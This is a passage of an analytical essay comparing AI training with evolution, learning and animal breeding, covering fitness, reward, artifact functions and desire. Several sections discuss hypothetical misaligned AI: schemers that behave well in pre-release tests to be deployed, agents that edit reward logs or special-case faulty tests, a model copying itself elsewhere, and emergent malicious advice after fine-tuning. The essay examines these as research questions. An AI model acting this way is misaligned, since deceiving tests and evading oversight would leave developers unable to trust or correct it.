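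Gradient descent can therefore resemble both evolution and lifetime learning. It builds the abilities that a model uses to learn within a conversation, as evolution built the brain. It also shapes a network in response to rewards that something else chose, as a person's experiences shape their brain.

### What each comparison implies

If training is like evolution, the training objective corresponds to fitness. We might then expect a network's goals to differ from the objective as much as human desires differ from a desire to spread one's genes. Yudkowsky and Soares use the comparison in roughly this way.

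If training is like lifetime learning, the training objective corresponds to felt reward, the brain's signal that something is good or bad. We should then compare a person's values with the rewards they have had. Suppose a girl's parents praise her whenever she practises the piano. As an adult, she may love music or mainly love applause. Either way, the praise helps explain her values much more directly than her ancestors' reproductive success does.

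Singh and colleagues point out that an animal's reward system is inside the body but outside the part of the animal that learns, so it belongs to the learner's environment. On this view, a grading program can be compared with a feeling even though the program is outside the network, because a brain together with its reward system corresponds to a network together with its grader.

Training is less like learning within a lifetime once it ends. People keep learning from rewards throughout their lives, but developers usually release a model with fixed parameters and nothing grading its outputs. In this respect, a released model is more like a genome. Its parameters don't change when users ask it something unlike anything in its training, just as a baby's liking for sugar doesn't change when food companies invent a new sweetener.

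The lifetime comparison also doesn't imply that a network will want reward. Byrnes thinks that a model trained on a reward function need not have the goal of maximising it, or even know what it is. Alex Turner's argument that reward shapes a network without having to become its goal fits the same comparison. *Reward Function Design* describes one way a network's goal can differ from the reward. Some systems judge a plan with a learned value function before carrying it out, and receive the reward only afterwards. Training makes the value function approximate the reward, but the approximation can fail in unfamiliar situations, just as someone might follow the smell of fresh bread to a shop selling scented candles.

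We also shouldn't expect a network to develop human values just because it learns somewhat as humans do. Human values depend partly on inborn rewards, perhaps including a liking for company and approval, and Byrnes expects developers to write their own reward functions instead of copying these. The choice of reward function affects behavior even if the learning rule stays the same. In Singh and colleagues' simulated world of food and water, every animal learned by the same method, but some reward functions led animals to spend so much time avoiding thirst that they rarely ate.

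## What in training plays the part of fitness?

Singh and colleagues gave each of their simulated animals two scores: a reward, which the animal learned from, and a fitness score, which the researchers used to find the reward functions that worked best. Hubinger and colleagues' mapping has only one such quantity on the AI side, the training objective, which takes the place of inclusive fitness. Whether it belongs there depends on what fitness does in biology, which people still argue about.

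### What fitness explains

Biologists use differences in fitness to explain why some types of organism become more common. This wouldn't work if an animal's fitness were just the number of offspring it actually had, because "fitter animals leave more offspring" would then only mean that animals with more offspring have more offspring. Ramsey and Pence, in *Fitness*, trace this objection back to Samuel Butler in 1879 and note that creationists still use it. Defining fitness this way would also make it impossible to tell selection from luck.

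In the late 1970s, some philosophers argued that fitness is a propensity, like the solubility of salt. A grain of salt is soluble even if it never touches water, and an animal can be disposed to have many offspring even if it happens to have none. The propensity includes a probability for each possible number of offspring, and the usual way to reduce it to a single number is to take the average number of offspring, weighted by those probabilities.

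The average number of offspring is sometimes the wrong measure of fitness. Suppose one type of plant leaves two seedlings every year, while another leaves four in a wet year and an average of half a seedling in a dry one. If wet and dry years are equally common, the second type has the higher average, 2.25. But over one wet year and one dry year it multiplies by 4 × 0.5 = 2, while the first type multiplies by 2 × 2 = 4. André Ariew and Richard Lewontin, among others, have argued that no single definition of fitness suits every organism and environment.

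In *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection*, Matthen and Ariew (2002) go further. They separate the everyday idea of fitness from the number that population geneticists use to make predictions, and deny that this number causes anything. It is like the average rate of return on an investment. If you put 100 pounds in an account that pays 10 per cent a year and 100 pounds in one that pays nothing, your average return is 5 per cent in the first year. After ten years it is 7.2 per cent, because most of the money is now in the better account. The average return measures how fast the total grows but doesn't cause the growth.

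On this bookkeeping view, good parental care in one population and a favourable sex ratio in another could give the same fitness numbers for different reasons. Defenders of the propensity view think fitness at least partly causes reproductive success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if fitness only expresses rates of reproduction, something else must explain why populations change.

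### Does selection maximise fitness?

Ecologists often assume that natural selection maximises fitness, while most population geneticists doubt it. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch distinguishes several meanings of "maximise". One is that selection steadily raises a population's average fitness, and another is that it stops only where the average is highest. Both claims hold in simple models with a single gene, random mating and fixed fitnesses, but they can fail when any of these assumptions changes. In 1964, Moran built a model with two genes in which average fitness falls over time, even though only selection is at work.

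Sex is part of the trouble, because it breaks up good combinations. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects people against malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease. If people with one copy have a fitness of 1, people with none have 0.8, and people with two have 0.2, the population settles at a point where only 32 per cent of newborns have one copy. This is because even when both parents have one copy, the best combination, only half their children on average inherit it.

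Competition causes a different problem. A plant that grows a trunk can shade its neighbours, so selection may favour trunks. Once every plant has one, they all shade each other and have less energy left for seeds than they had as bushes. Each tree may still be doing as well as it can given what the others do, because a bush among trees would do worse. Birch thinks this is a meaningful kind of maximisation, though it leaves the population far from its best.

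R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" doesn't establish the general claim. On a newer reading, the theorem is exactly true for almost any population, but it covers only part of the change in average fitness, and Birch doesn't think this part has the significance people hoped for. He suggests looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, then showing that a particular trait evolved under those conditions.

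Gradient descent lowers loss more reliably than natural selection raises fitness. If the objective stays fixed, the gradient is exact and the steps are small enough, each step lowers the loss until the gradient reaches zero. Training also has no equivalent of genetic recombination, which can undo an improvement from one generation to the next.

### A measure of selection or its target?

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI safety, argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* that evolution was never optimising for fitness. He imagines breeding moths for a light colour. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a gene for lightness, 48 have one copy and 16 have none. He lets all the moths with two copies breed, three quarters of those with one, and half of those with none. The moths that breed carry 90 per cent of the light gene's copies and 65 per cent of the dark gene's, so the light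 gene's share of all copies rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent.

The light gene now has the higher fitness, but Sotala was breeding for lightness, not fitness. If he had preferred dark moths, the dark gene would have had the higher fitness. He thinks the same is true when birds do the selecting, and in nature the favoured trait keeps changing. For example, some bacteria make a poison along with its antidote. Once all their rivals also have the antidote, selection favours bacteria that don't waste energy on the poison. The antidote then becomes useless and disappears too, after which making the poison is an advantage again.

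Others have defended similar views about fitness outside work on AI. *Concepts of fitness and selection* argues that on each of four major definitions, fitness measures the intensity of selection, which is why biologists can state the basic theory without mentioning fitness. Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* distinguishes definitions of selection that require differences in fitness from those that require a trait to have a causal effect. Sotala's moths fit the trait-centred kind more naturally.

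Sotala argues that evolution selected for particular desires, such as wanting sex and children, and that most people still have these. He is criticising a common argument that an AI system may abandon what its developers trained it for, just as humans use contraception although evolution optimised them for inclusive fitness. Developers could train a system for one thing from the beginning, so its goal might be more reliable than ours.

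One of Sotala's readers replied that the argument doesn't require evolution to have had a single target, only that a drive can stay the same while its results change a great deal. People have feared death and cared about others for a very long time, but these feelings led them to eradicate smallpox only recently. Sotala agreed that old drives can produce new behaviour, but he thought this was a poor example of values going badly wrong, because our distant ancestors would have understood and even cheered the people fighting smallpox.

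The reader is right about what the argument needs. Someone who satisfies a sweet tooth with a diet drink gets neither calories nor descendants, whichever of the two we say selection favoured. Sotala's point counts more against a stronger version of the argument, in which selection pushed as hard as it could to make humans care about one thing and failed, because nothing in evolution represented that thing or held it constant.

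### What is different about a training objective

Engineers write the training objective down before training starts, while biologists have to work out afterwards what selection favoured. The objective is also a cause of what the network learns. If an engineer reverses the sign of a reward by mistake, the network learns the opposite behaviour, but a biologist's mistake about a moth's fitness doesn't affect how moths evolve. So the bookkeeping view is wrong about reward, whatever its merits in biology.

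People can know the formula for the reward without knowing which behaviour it favours. Part of the reward may come from another network that predicts human ratings, and nobody can tell just by inspecting that network what it will score highly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy add in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it.

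The procedure also computes the objective on each example. A language model gets a loss for every passage it is trained on, whereas a hare's reproductive success depends on its whole life. This makes the objective far more informative than reproductive success, but also more local, since the loss on one passage doesn't measure whether the network will do well next year.

Developers also replace the objective between stages of training. During pretraining, a model lowers its loss by correctly predicting an insult, but later it may get less reward for writing one. Sotala compares the changing selection on his bacteria to rewarding AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, first for winning and then for losing. Training a language model can involve reversals of this kind, so his contrast between changing selection in evolution and a constant objective in training holds only within a stage. In biology,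 light and dark colours each spread among moths for the same reason, that they helped moths leave descendants, but no single formula covers pretraining and everything that follows it.

Finally, a network's loss on a passage doesn't depend on how well other networks predict it. Rivals matter only if engineers arrange it, as when a program learns Go by playing against copies of itself. Reinforcement learning methods that compare several answers to the same question are a partial exception. An answer with a reward of 0.6 gets a credit of +0.2 if the average reward is 0.4, but −0.2 if the average is 0.8. Adding 10 to every reward would not change the credits. The credit is therefore more like relative fitness than the reward is, although it compares answers from one network rather than individuals in a population.

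### Turner's claim about reward

Even if reward caused all of a network's dispositions, the network wouldn't have to want reward. Alex Turner made this argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. An example is someone who would rather have the pleasure of pizza than the pizza.

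Turner suggests replacing the word "reward", which sounds like something an agent would enjoy, with "cognition-updater". Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that the button changes its network. It could press the button itself, but Turner asks why it would. Its training strengthened computations about rubbish, and pressing the button would only make it more likely to press the button again. A robot that wants clean floors has a reason not to press it, since the changes to its network might make it stop caring about floors.

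Turner accepts that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but denies that this shows they will be reward optimisers. By the same reasoning, Turner argues, evolution should have produced animals that pursue inclusive fitness, and it didn't. Sotala would object to this description of evolution, but Turner's point doesn't depend on it. Selection for reward is equally strong selection for anything that always accompanies reward, like the red doors in Hubinger and colleagues' maze.

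Textbook theorems guarantee that some learning methods find the policy that earns the most reward, but only under conditions that real agents don't meet, such as trying every action often enough. Turner remarks that if the theorems applied to people, our brains would force us all to become drug addicts.

Turner's essay makes a logical point and a prediction. The logical point, which is much stronger, is that reinforcement learning doesn't by definition make reward the agent's goal. *Two notions of a goal* describes this as the difference between a success metric, by which we judge how well an agent is doing, and a target state, which the agent tries to bring about. The prediction is that agents won't come to care mainly about reward. Turner allowed that an agent could become reward-seeking if it was already thinking about reward when it received some, since training would strengthen those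 thoughts too. He later said the essay applied only to certain methods, including the policy-gradient methods common in training language models.

The robot starts out knowing nothing about reward, but a language model has already been trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed this case. It weakens his prediction, because the model may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed Turner's essay favourably, later added that its main point is quite compatible with models that seek reward. Experiments are needed to find out how often models do this.

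### The behavioural selection model

If selecting for reward also selects for anything that goes along with it, we need a way to tell which motives training favours. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) offers one. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the network that affects what the network does. Turner's robot, for example, might have a pattern that makes it reach for rubbish whenever it sees some nearby.

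A pattern has influence to the extent that the network would act differently without it. As an illustration, Mallen and Shlegeris suggest removing the pattern and measuring how far the probabilities of the network's actions move:

influence = KL(actions without the pattern ‖ actions with it).

KL is a standard measure of how different two sets of probabilities are. Suppose a robot reaches for rubbish 90 per cent of the time, but only 50 per cent of the time after researchers remove the pattern. The pattern's influence in that situation is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If removing the pattern changes nothing, its influence is zero. A pattern with a lot of influence makes a large difference in many situations.

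A pattern is selected when it gains influence. Some patterns are motivations, which favour whatever actions the network expects to bring about a certain result. In this model, "motivation" is only a term for predicting behaviour and doesn't imply that the network contains anything that looks like a desire, so even a tendency to close every bracket in a program counts.

Mallen and Shlegeris then draw a graph of causes and effects for an agent that writes programs. Its reward on each task is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. Simplified, the graph is:

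program → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term results

Reward leads to influence in deployment, when people use the finished model, because reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns behind successful actions. To assess how fit a motivation is, we ask which actions it would lead to and trace their effects on influence in deployment. A motivation can be fit without lying on the main causal path from actions to influence, as long as pursuing it usually causes something on that path.

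### Caring about the number in the log file

Suppose the training program also writes each reward to a log file, and an agent cares about making the logged number high. That number comes after the reward and has no effect on training.

If the agent can't change the file, its best option is to pass the tests. This earns it a reward of, say, 1 and puts a 1 in the file. If similar attempts earn 0.5 on average, its credit is +0.5, and training strengthens the motivation. Suppose a more capable version of the agent finds out how to edit the file. It writes in 100 and ignores the tests, so the reward that training uses is 0. Its credit is −0.5, and training weakens the motivation.

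So the same motivation can be fit in a weak agent and unfit in a stronger one. A taste for sweetness was similarly a good guide to energy until people could make sweet things that contained none. Unlike evolution, training can correct the agent as soon as it edits the file in a scored episode, but nothing will correct an agent that first learns how to edit the file after training has ended.

### Three kinds of motivation that score equally well

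Suppose the agent's program has to pass ten tests, one of which is faulty. A program that does what the developers intended passes nine tests and gets 0.6 from the reward model, for a total of 9.6. A program that includes a special answer for the faulty test and some flattering comments passes all ten and gets 0.9, for a total of 10.9. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motivation that could lead an agent to write the higher-scoring program.

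Some agents would be fitness-seekers, which pursue selection, or something that closely causes it, for its own sake. The most familiar example is a reward-seeker, which writes a program because it expects a high reward. Another is an influence-seeker, which wants its current motivations to keep shaping what the model does.

A schemer wants something that being selected would help it achieve. It might want as many paperclips as possible to exist in the long run, and expect to make more if its motivations survive training. It writes the program only as a means to that goal. Almost any long-term goal could lead to the same behaviour, so the goal is hard to predict. But a schemer isn't always as fit as a fitness-seeker. If it saw a better way to get paperclips, such as copying itself to another computer, it might give up some influence in deployment to pursue that instead.

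The remaining possibility is a patchwork of narrower aims, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge. One aim might be to pass tests, even wrong ones, and another to write comments that the reward model scores highly. Some aims may be active only in certain situations, and some may be fixed habits with no further purpose. With the right balance, these aims also earn 10.9.

All three earn the same reward on this task, so the reward alone doesn't favour any of them. In biology, evolution clearly produced the patchwork. People want sweetness, company and freedom from pain, and hardly anyone tries to maximise their inclusive fitness. Hubinger and colleagues attribute this to early humans' ignorance of DNA and to the amount of reasoning that pursuing fitness would take. But a language model has information about reward and can often work out how to get it, so this explanation gives less reason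 to expect a patchwork in AI.

Variety in training also favours more general motivations. Training strengthens a narrow aim only on tasks where it applies, while reward-seeking can help on every task, including new ones for which the agent has no suitable habits. But if developers use only a handful of reward functions, an agent may do well enough with one aim for each.

Factors other than fitness also matter, and Mallen and Shlegeris compare them to the prior probabilities in a Bayesian calculation. A network starts with the tendencies it learned from human text, and reinforcement learning often doesn't go on long enough to replace them. Simple motivations may be easier for a network to store, and some may take less reasoning to act on. There are also far more possible long-term goals than ways to seek reward, which might make schemers more likely. One reader objected that counting goals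 doesn't help unless we know which ones networks tend to learn.

The motivation the developers intended earned only 9.6 in the example, so training selects against it. It might still survive if the agent never tries the special answer, or if a few minor habits make up the missing points.

### Why influence fits better than reward

Getting the most reward stops being the same as being the fittest once developers test a model before releasing it. In one kind of test, they truthfully offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train this tendency away, while an influence-seeker refuses because it could lose its influence by accepting.

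Biologists often divide fitness into surviving to maturity and having offspring afterwards. An animal that would have had twenty young isn't fit if it almost always dies before it can breed. Similarly, suppose one set of motivations earns a reward of 10.9 in training but passes the developers' tests only one time in ten, while another earns 10.6 and passes nine times in ten. The second is nine times as likely to reach users, despite its lower reward. Influence in deployment depends on both earning reward and passing the tests, so reward alone is an incomplete measure of it.

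Influence also resembles fitness in that no part of the training program computes it. We estimate it from what a pattern would do and how the training and testing would respond. This suggests that fitness has no single counterpart in training. Reward, which changes the network directly, is more like one cause of reproductive success, such as getting enough food. Influence summarizes how well a pattern does overall. The resemblance is incomplete, because a pattern can gain influence without leaving any copies, while a fit animal's genes spread only by being copied.

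The old complaint that explanations by fitness are circular applies to influence as well. Saying that patterns that gain influence end up with influence explains nothing. The behavioural selection model avoids this in the same way as the propensity view of fitness, by predicting a pattern's success from what the pattern would tend to cause. Its predictions can therefore be wrong, for instance if the graph leaves out an important cause.

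Testing models before release can favour motivations that developers don't want. A schemer may behave well in tests because it wants to be released, so careless testing could remove the reward-seekers and keep the schemers. Mallen and Shlegeris note that a schemer might still reveal itself, since it has to tell real opportunities from traps. They also warn that developers who keep adjusting their training until a model passes may only teach it to recognise tests.

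### Path dependence and reflection

The graph describes one typical episode and leaves out the order of training, which Mallen and Shlegeris admit may matter a great deal. A model that gets caught cheating early on might stop trying, and so never discover a subtler way to cheat that would have earned more reward. If it would try the subtler method in only one episode out of 100,000, there is about a 90 per cent chance that it never does so in 10,000 episodes, and then the reward for that method has no effect. To predict the result, we would need to know what the model was like at each stage of training, which a graph of a single episode doesn't show.

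The model also barely covers reflection. Oliver Habryka, commenting on the post, expects reflection to be one of the main things that shape the motives of powerful AI systems. Someone who grew up enjoying meat may give it up after thinking about how farms treat animals, even if their friends disapprove and they miss the taste. An AI system that reasons for long enough might change its aims in a similar way, especially if it can save its conclusions in a memory that other copies read. Past rewards would help explain why it reasons as it does, but we might learn very little from them about what it will conclude.

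## Do developers' intentions add a level that nature lacks?

The people who choose a network's rewards have aims of their own. Suppose a company builds a chatbot to answer parents' questions about food. It starts with a pretrained language model, pays raters to compare pairs of answers, and uses reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The company wants high ratings because it thinks highly rated answers will tend to be accurate, and it wants accurate answers because they will keep parents subscribing.

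Nobody chose fitness in this way. A taste for sugar evolved because it helped animals leave more descendants. The explanation stops there, because nobody set up natural selection in order to get more animals.

### A purpose behind the objective

By Sober and Wilson's definition, the company wants high ratings only as a means, and its belief that they will bring accurate answers may be false. Many parents think sugar makes children hyperactive, though controlled trials have generally found no such effect. If most raters agree with these parents, then when a user asks whether sugar has this effect, a confident "yes" might win 70 per cent of comparisons with a correct "no". Training then makes "yes" more common, so the objective serves the company's purpose badly. Fitness can't be a poor means to an end in this way, because natural selection has no purpose.

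The ultimate end of a disposition is the effect that explains why training strengthened it. Training strengthened the false answer about sugar because raters liked it, so the company's purpose is not the ultimate end of everything the chatbot does. The company's wish for accuracy explains why there are raters at all, but it affects the network only through what the staff do, such as choosing the text, instructing the raters and rejecting bad models. It therefore does nothing to correct the mistake about sugar unless someone notices it. If someone does, and tells the raters to check medical sources, the wish for accuracy helps to explain why the next version answers correctly.

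Developers therefore add a level, with ends that can differ from both the training objective and anything the network pursues. Their ends may also differ from one another's, as when an engineer cares about children's health and an investor cares about the share price.

### Where artifacts get their functions

Philosophers disagree about whether a made thing gets its function from someone's purpose or from its history. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes several approaches. One bases the function on what the designers intended, and another on what users do with the thing. A third treats it as a part's contribution to a larger system, as when a spam filter helps an email system, and a fourth traces it to a history of selection and use.

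All of these give the same answer for most chairs, but they can differ on a screwdriver that a family uses only to open paint tins. Neural networks are harder still, because engineers choose the overall design but training produces the circuits.

### Predicting words and describing the world

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) appeal to history to address whether a language model's internal states can be about anything other than text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had suggested they can't, using a story about two castaways on separate islands who send each other telegraph messages. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and sends its own replies. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but nothing seems to connect its signals to coconuts.

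Coelho Mollo and Millière think a state represents something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and carrying that information was useful in past evolution or learning. For example, certain nerve cells in the brain have the function of detecting edges in what an animal sees. A cell that fires when there is no edge is making a mistake, but it would be hard to call this a mistake if the cell had no function.

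They then distinguish a language model's proximate function, which is to predict the next word, from its ultimate functions, which are the broader things it does by predicting words, such as describing the world accurately. Mayr would instead have counted better prediction as an ultimate cause, because it explains why a circuit grew stronger during pretraining.

In their view, the clearest source of ultimate functions is fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining. If raters reward accuracy, training favours internal states that help the model give true answers. Rewarding helpfulness can have a similar effect, because advice only helps if it works in the real world. The model needn't be right very often for these states to have that function. Prey animals often flee from predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator, but the function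 of their alarm is still to detect predators.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining can sometimes be enough. Suppose a text describes 20 kinds of weather, each in the same 1,000 styles. A network could memorise all 20,000 descriptions, or it could learn the 20 kinds of weather and the 1,000 styles separately, which is only 1,020 things. So keeping track of what the text is about can be an efficient way to predict it.

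Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. It developed internal states that encode whether each square is "mine", "yours" or "empty". When Nanda and colleagues changed a piece from "yours" to "mine" in these states, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. The network was evidently using the states to determine which moves were legal.

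But most text doesn't follow exact rules as Othello does. On a web page by a worried parent, the best prediction may be that sugar makes children wild, whether or not that is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore expect pretraining to confer such functions only in limited areas.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" like fine-tuning could determine whether a model's outputs mean anything, when pretraining is the main reason these models are so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and being meaningful are separate matters, since even simple animals have internal states that represent things. In a 2026 blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they note that models' abilities depend more and more on fine-tuning, which makes it less marginal.

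Grindrod prefers to start from the language. A chatbot's sentence can be about sugar because it uses English words, which had their meanings before anyone built the chatbot. The sentence can be meaningful, and can be false, even if none of the network's internal states represents sugar.

### Truth or what the raters believe

Rewarding answers that raters consider accurate may not select for accuracy. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that language models have trouble meeting the requirement of a suitable selection history. It concludes that the internal states of pretrained models represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts those states towards representing what people believe.

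In the sugar example, the rewards depend on agreement with the raters. If the raters changed their minds about sugar, the rewards would change even though the facts hadn't. If new trials overturned the old ones and no rater heard about it, the rewards would stay the same. Cases where truth and agreement with the raters differ show which one makes the difference, as the round green marble does in Sober's filter. Most of the time the raters are right, so agreeing with them and telling the truth earn the same reward.

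Cojocariu (2026) makes a related objection in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*. Theories that explain representation by selection became credible through their application to animals, which have to find food and escape predators. A hare that fails to notice a fox may die regardless of what anyone thinks, but a chatbot loses reward for a mistake only if a rater objects. Cojocariu therefore thinks that a language model's connection to the world derives from the people who rate it.

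Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also rely on others for much of what they know, for instance about quarks and ancient cities. This is a good reply to the complaint that a language model's contact with the world is indirect, but it is less helpful for deciding whether training favoured truth or agreement.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes a similar difficulty. In some language models, the internal states for colour words have a pattern of similarities somewhat like that of the colours themselves. But the states might match the colours only because they match how people use colour words, which reflects the colours. To say that the model represents colours, we would need to know that the match with the colours themselves explains its success at some task.

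The objection about raters has less force when a reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as when a program checks whether the model's code runs. The problem returns if the checker is faulty. The conference paper argues that a system can understand things about the world without having internal states directed at the world, and it doesn't conclude that language models are incompetent.

### Intentions and parts that nobody designed

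Unlike a watchmaker, who knows what each wheel in a watch is supposed to do, the company's engineers may not know that a particular circuit in the chatbot exists, even though they know what they want from the chatbot. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 paper for the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, Hurshman (2024) concludes that the parts of opaque neural networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the parts work.

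The paper disagrees. (An "etiological" function is one that comes from a thing's history, such as a selected-effect function.) It proposes that an AI system has a "deployment function" to do X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. Whatever a part of the system does that contributes to X is then that part's function. For example, if the company deploys the chatbot to answer questions correctly, and a circuit helps by tracking which foods contain sugar, then tracking this is the circuit's function.

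The paper's example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans didn't know about these structures, but they wanted concrete that could withstand the sea. The paper argues that forming the plates is the minerals' function because this is how they contribute to that purpose. If the plates didn't form in a batch, the minerals would be failing to perform their function.

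This is a plausible reply to Hurshman. We can want a result without knowing how the parts will produce it, and still say that a part has failed. But someone has to want the result. Suppose a circuit in the chatbot adds flattery because raters enjoyed it. Flattering parents is a deployment function of that circuit if the company also wants parents to enjoy their conversations and come back, but not if it wants only accurate answers.

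The definition is also broad. If a swindler uses the chatbot to write fraudulent letters, writing them becomes one of its deployment functions, and the chatbot would fail to perform that function if it refused. We would therefore have to specify whose purpose we mean.

The paper's main argument for deployment functions is that they suit researchers who study the insides of AI models. These researchers mostly want to explain how a model performs the tasks we use it for now, and to predict and fix its failures. But training history can also help predict failures. If we know training rewarded agreement with raters, we should expect mistakes wherever the raters were often wrong.

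### One answer, several ends

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether sugar makes children hyperactive, and it says yes. Whether we count this as a failure depends on where we think the chatbot's functions come from.

| Source of the function | What the answer is for | Is "yes" a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Continuing the text as its writer would | Not if the writer would say yes |
| Fine-tuning, if it selected for accuracy | Telling parents what is true | Yes |
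| Fine-tuning, if it selected for agreement | Matching what raters believe | Not if raters believe it |
| The company's intentions | Informing parents, so that they keep subscribing | Yes |
| The parent's use | Deciding whether to hide the sweets | Yes |

If Hurshman is right, the company can complain about the chatbot's answer, but it can't complain that a circuit failed to work as intended, because the company had no intentions about circuits.

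Coelho Mollo and Millière give an extreme case in which a network's history and its developers' intentions lead to different conclusions about its functions. An untrained network's random starting parameters happen to be identical to the trained chatbot's. On their view, this network's internal states have no functions and represent nothing, because nothing selected them. A network that reached the same parameters through pretraining alone would lack only the functions that the chatbot got from fine-tuning. The company could still deploy either network immediately, which would give it the same deployment functions as the chatbot.

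All three networks would give parents the same answers. The theories therefore don't differ on what the chatbot will do, and which one we choose depends on what we want to explain. To find out why the chatbot says yes, we need to know what its training rewarded. To decide whether the company should fix it, we need to know what the company and the parents want. Even then, we wouldn't know whether the chatbot itself is trying to inform parents, please them or do anything else.

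It may also be unclear whether the function belongs to the language model or to the larger system it is part of. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe in their blog post that many AI systems now combine language models with search, memory and other tools. If the chatbot looks up every claim in a medical database, the company's purpose applies to the whole system, while the training history may belong only to the language model.

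### Are AI systems more like dogs?

Selective breeding also has a level of intention, so it may be a better comparison for training than natural selection is. Breeders choose which animals mate, and they often choose where the animals live and what they have to do. Developers similarly choose the training text, tasks and rewards.

People selected dogs largely for how they behave around people. Dogs mostly behave as breeders wanted, and that is a better test of success than whether they try to maximise their genetic fitness, which no breeder was aiming for. Compared with wolves, they reportedly have lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol and a stronger hormonal response to human faces, and few attack people unprompted. This suggests that selecting for a kind of behaviour can work quite well, even though natural selection for fitness left humans wanting other things.

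But breeding also shows that a breeder's purpose can differ from an animal's. A shepherd wants the sheep moved and breeds from the dogs that move them best. The dogs seem to enjoy stalking, chasing and gathering things, and a collie with no sheep may try to herd children or bicycles. Like developers, the shepherd selected for behavior, and that behavior didn't determine what the dogs would like.

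Breeders can also choose badly. They gave bulldogs flat faces because people liked the look, and many bulldogs struggle to breathe as a result. Chatbots that flatter people are similar, because the people who reward them may enjoy the flattery and still be worse off for it.

Even a well-behaved dog might not be safe with much greater powers. If dogs that love human company became far more intelligent than we are, they might replace us with companions they liked better. But people who bred dogs for intelligence over many generations would have time to notice such tendencies and breed against them. Developers could likewise adjust a model's aims as its abilities grow, if they stopped often enough to check them.

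In some ways training gives developers more control than breeders, who have to wait for a useful mutation or a lucky combination of genes. A language model can also explain at length what people want from a companion, while a dog's genome doesn't appear to contain anything like that concept. Developers can train the model on a written description of the values they want it to have. Understanding those values doesn't guarantee that the model will act on them, since it can also imitate villains described in its training data.

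These advantages make training look more like learning within a lifetime. But parents can't choose what a child's brain finds rewarding. Bullying and cheating sometimes feel good, and children have to learn not to do them anyway. Developers can choose what to reward, as breeders can, though they may struggle to write a reward that favours only the conduct they want.

Training can also have effects that we wouldn't expect from training dogs or raising children. Teaching a dog to dig up flowers doesn't usually make it bite people. But in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began to give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming.

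## Are a network's dispositions like an animal's desires?

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. Betley and colleagues' model showed one when it began to give malicious advice. A glass has a disposition to break when dropped, and nobody thinks it wants to break, so the advice alone doesn't show that the model wanted to harm anyone. An animal's desires also make it act, but much more flexibly than brittleness makes a glass break.

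### What a desire adds

Suppose a woman takes an umbrella to work because she wants to stay dry and thinks it will rain. If she hears that the forecast was wrong, she will leave the umbrella at home, although she wants to stay dry as much as before. If the umbrella breaks, she may take a raincoat or catch the bus. If she no longer minds getting wet, she won't bother with any of them. Someone who carries an umbrella purely from habit will carry it in all of these cases.

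We can't work out a desire from behaviour alone. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, points out that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. For example, a hare that runs towards a fox may not have seen it.

The most widely held theories define desire by its effect on action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) begins with the simplest of these, which holds that to want something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This implies that a person who tends to stutter wants to stutter. A better version holds that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to bring it about. But the philosopher Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who doesn't want to double fault, but who believes that serving in a certain way will make him do so and gets so nervous that he serves that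 way.

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid this problem by appealing to functions. On their view, a desire is a state whose function is to make us act to satisfy it, and the player's belief doesn't have the function of making him double fault. Whether a network has desires would then depend partly on its training history.

Other theories define desire by the pleasure we take in getting something, by its seeming good to us, or by the way our attention keeps returning to reasons for having it. Holistic theories count a state as a desire if it has enough of these features. Theories based on pleasure are hard to apply to a network, and harder to test than theories based on action. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reviews three studies that found internal states in language models resembling pleasure or displeasure, and argues that these states could instead be preferences, judgements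 of value, or part of playing a character.

### The devaluation test

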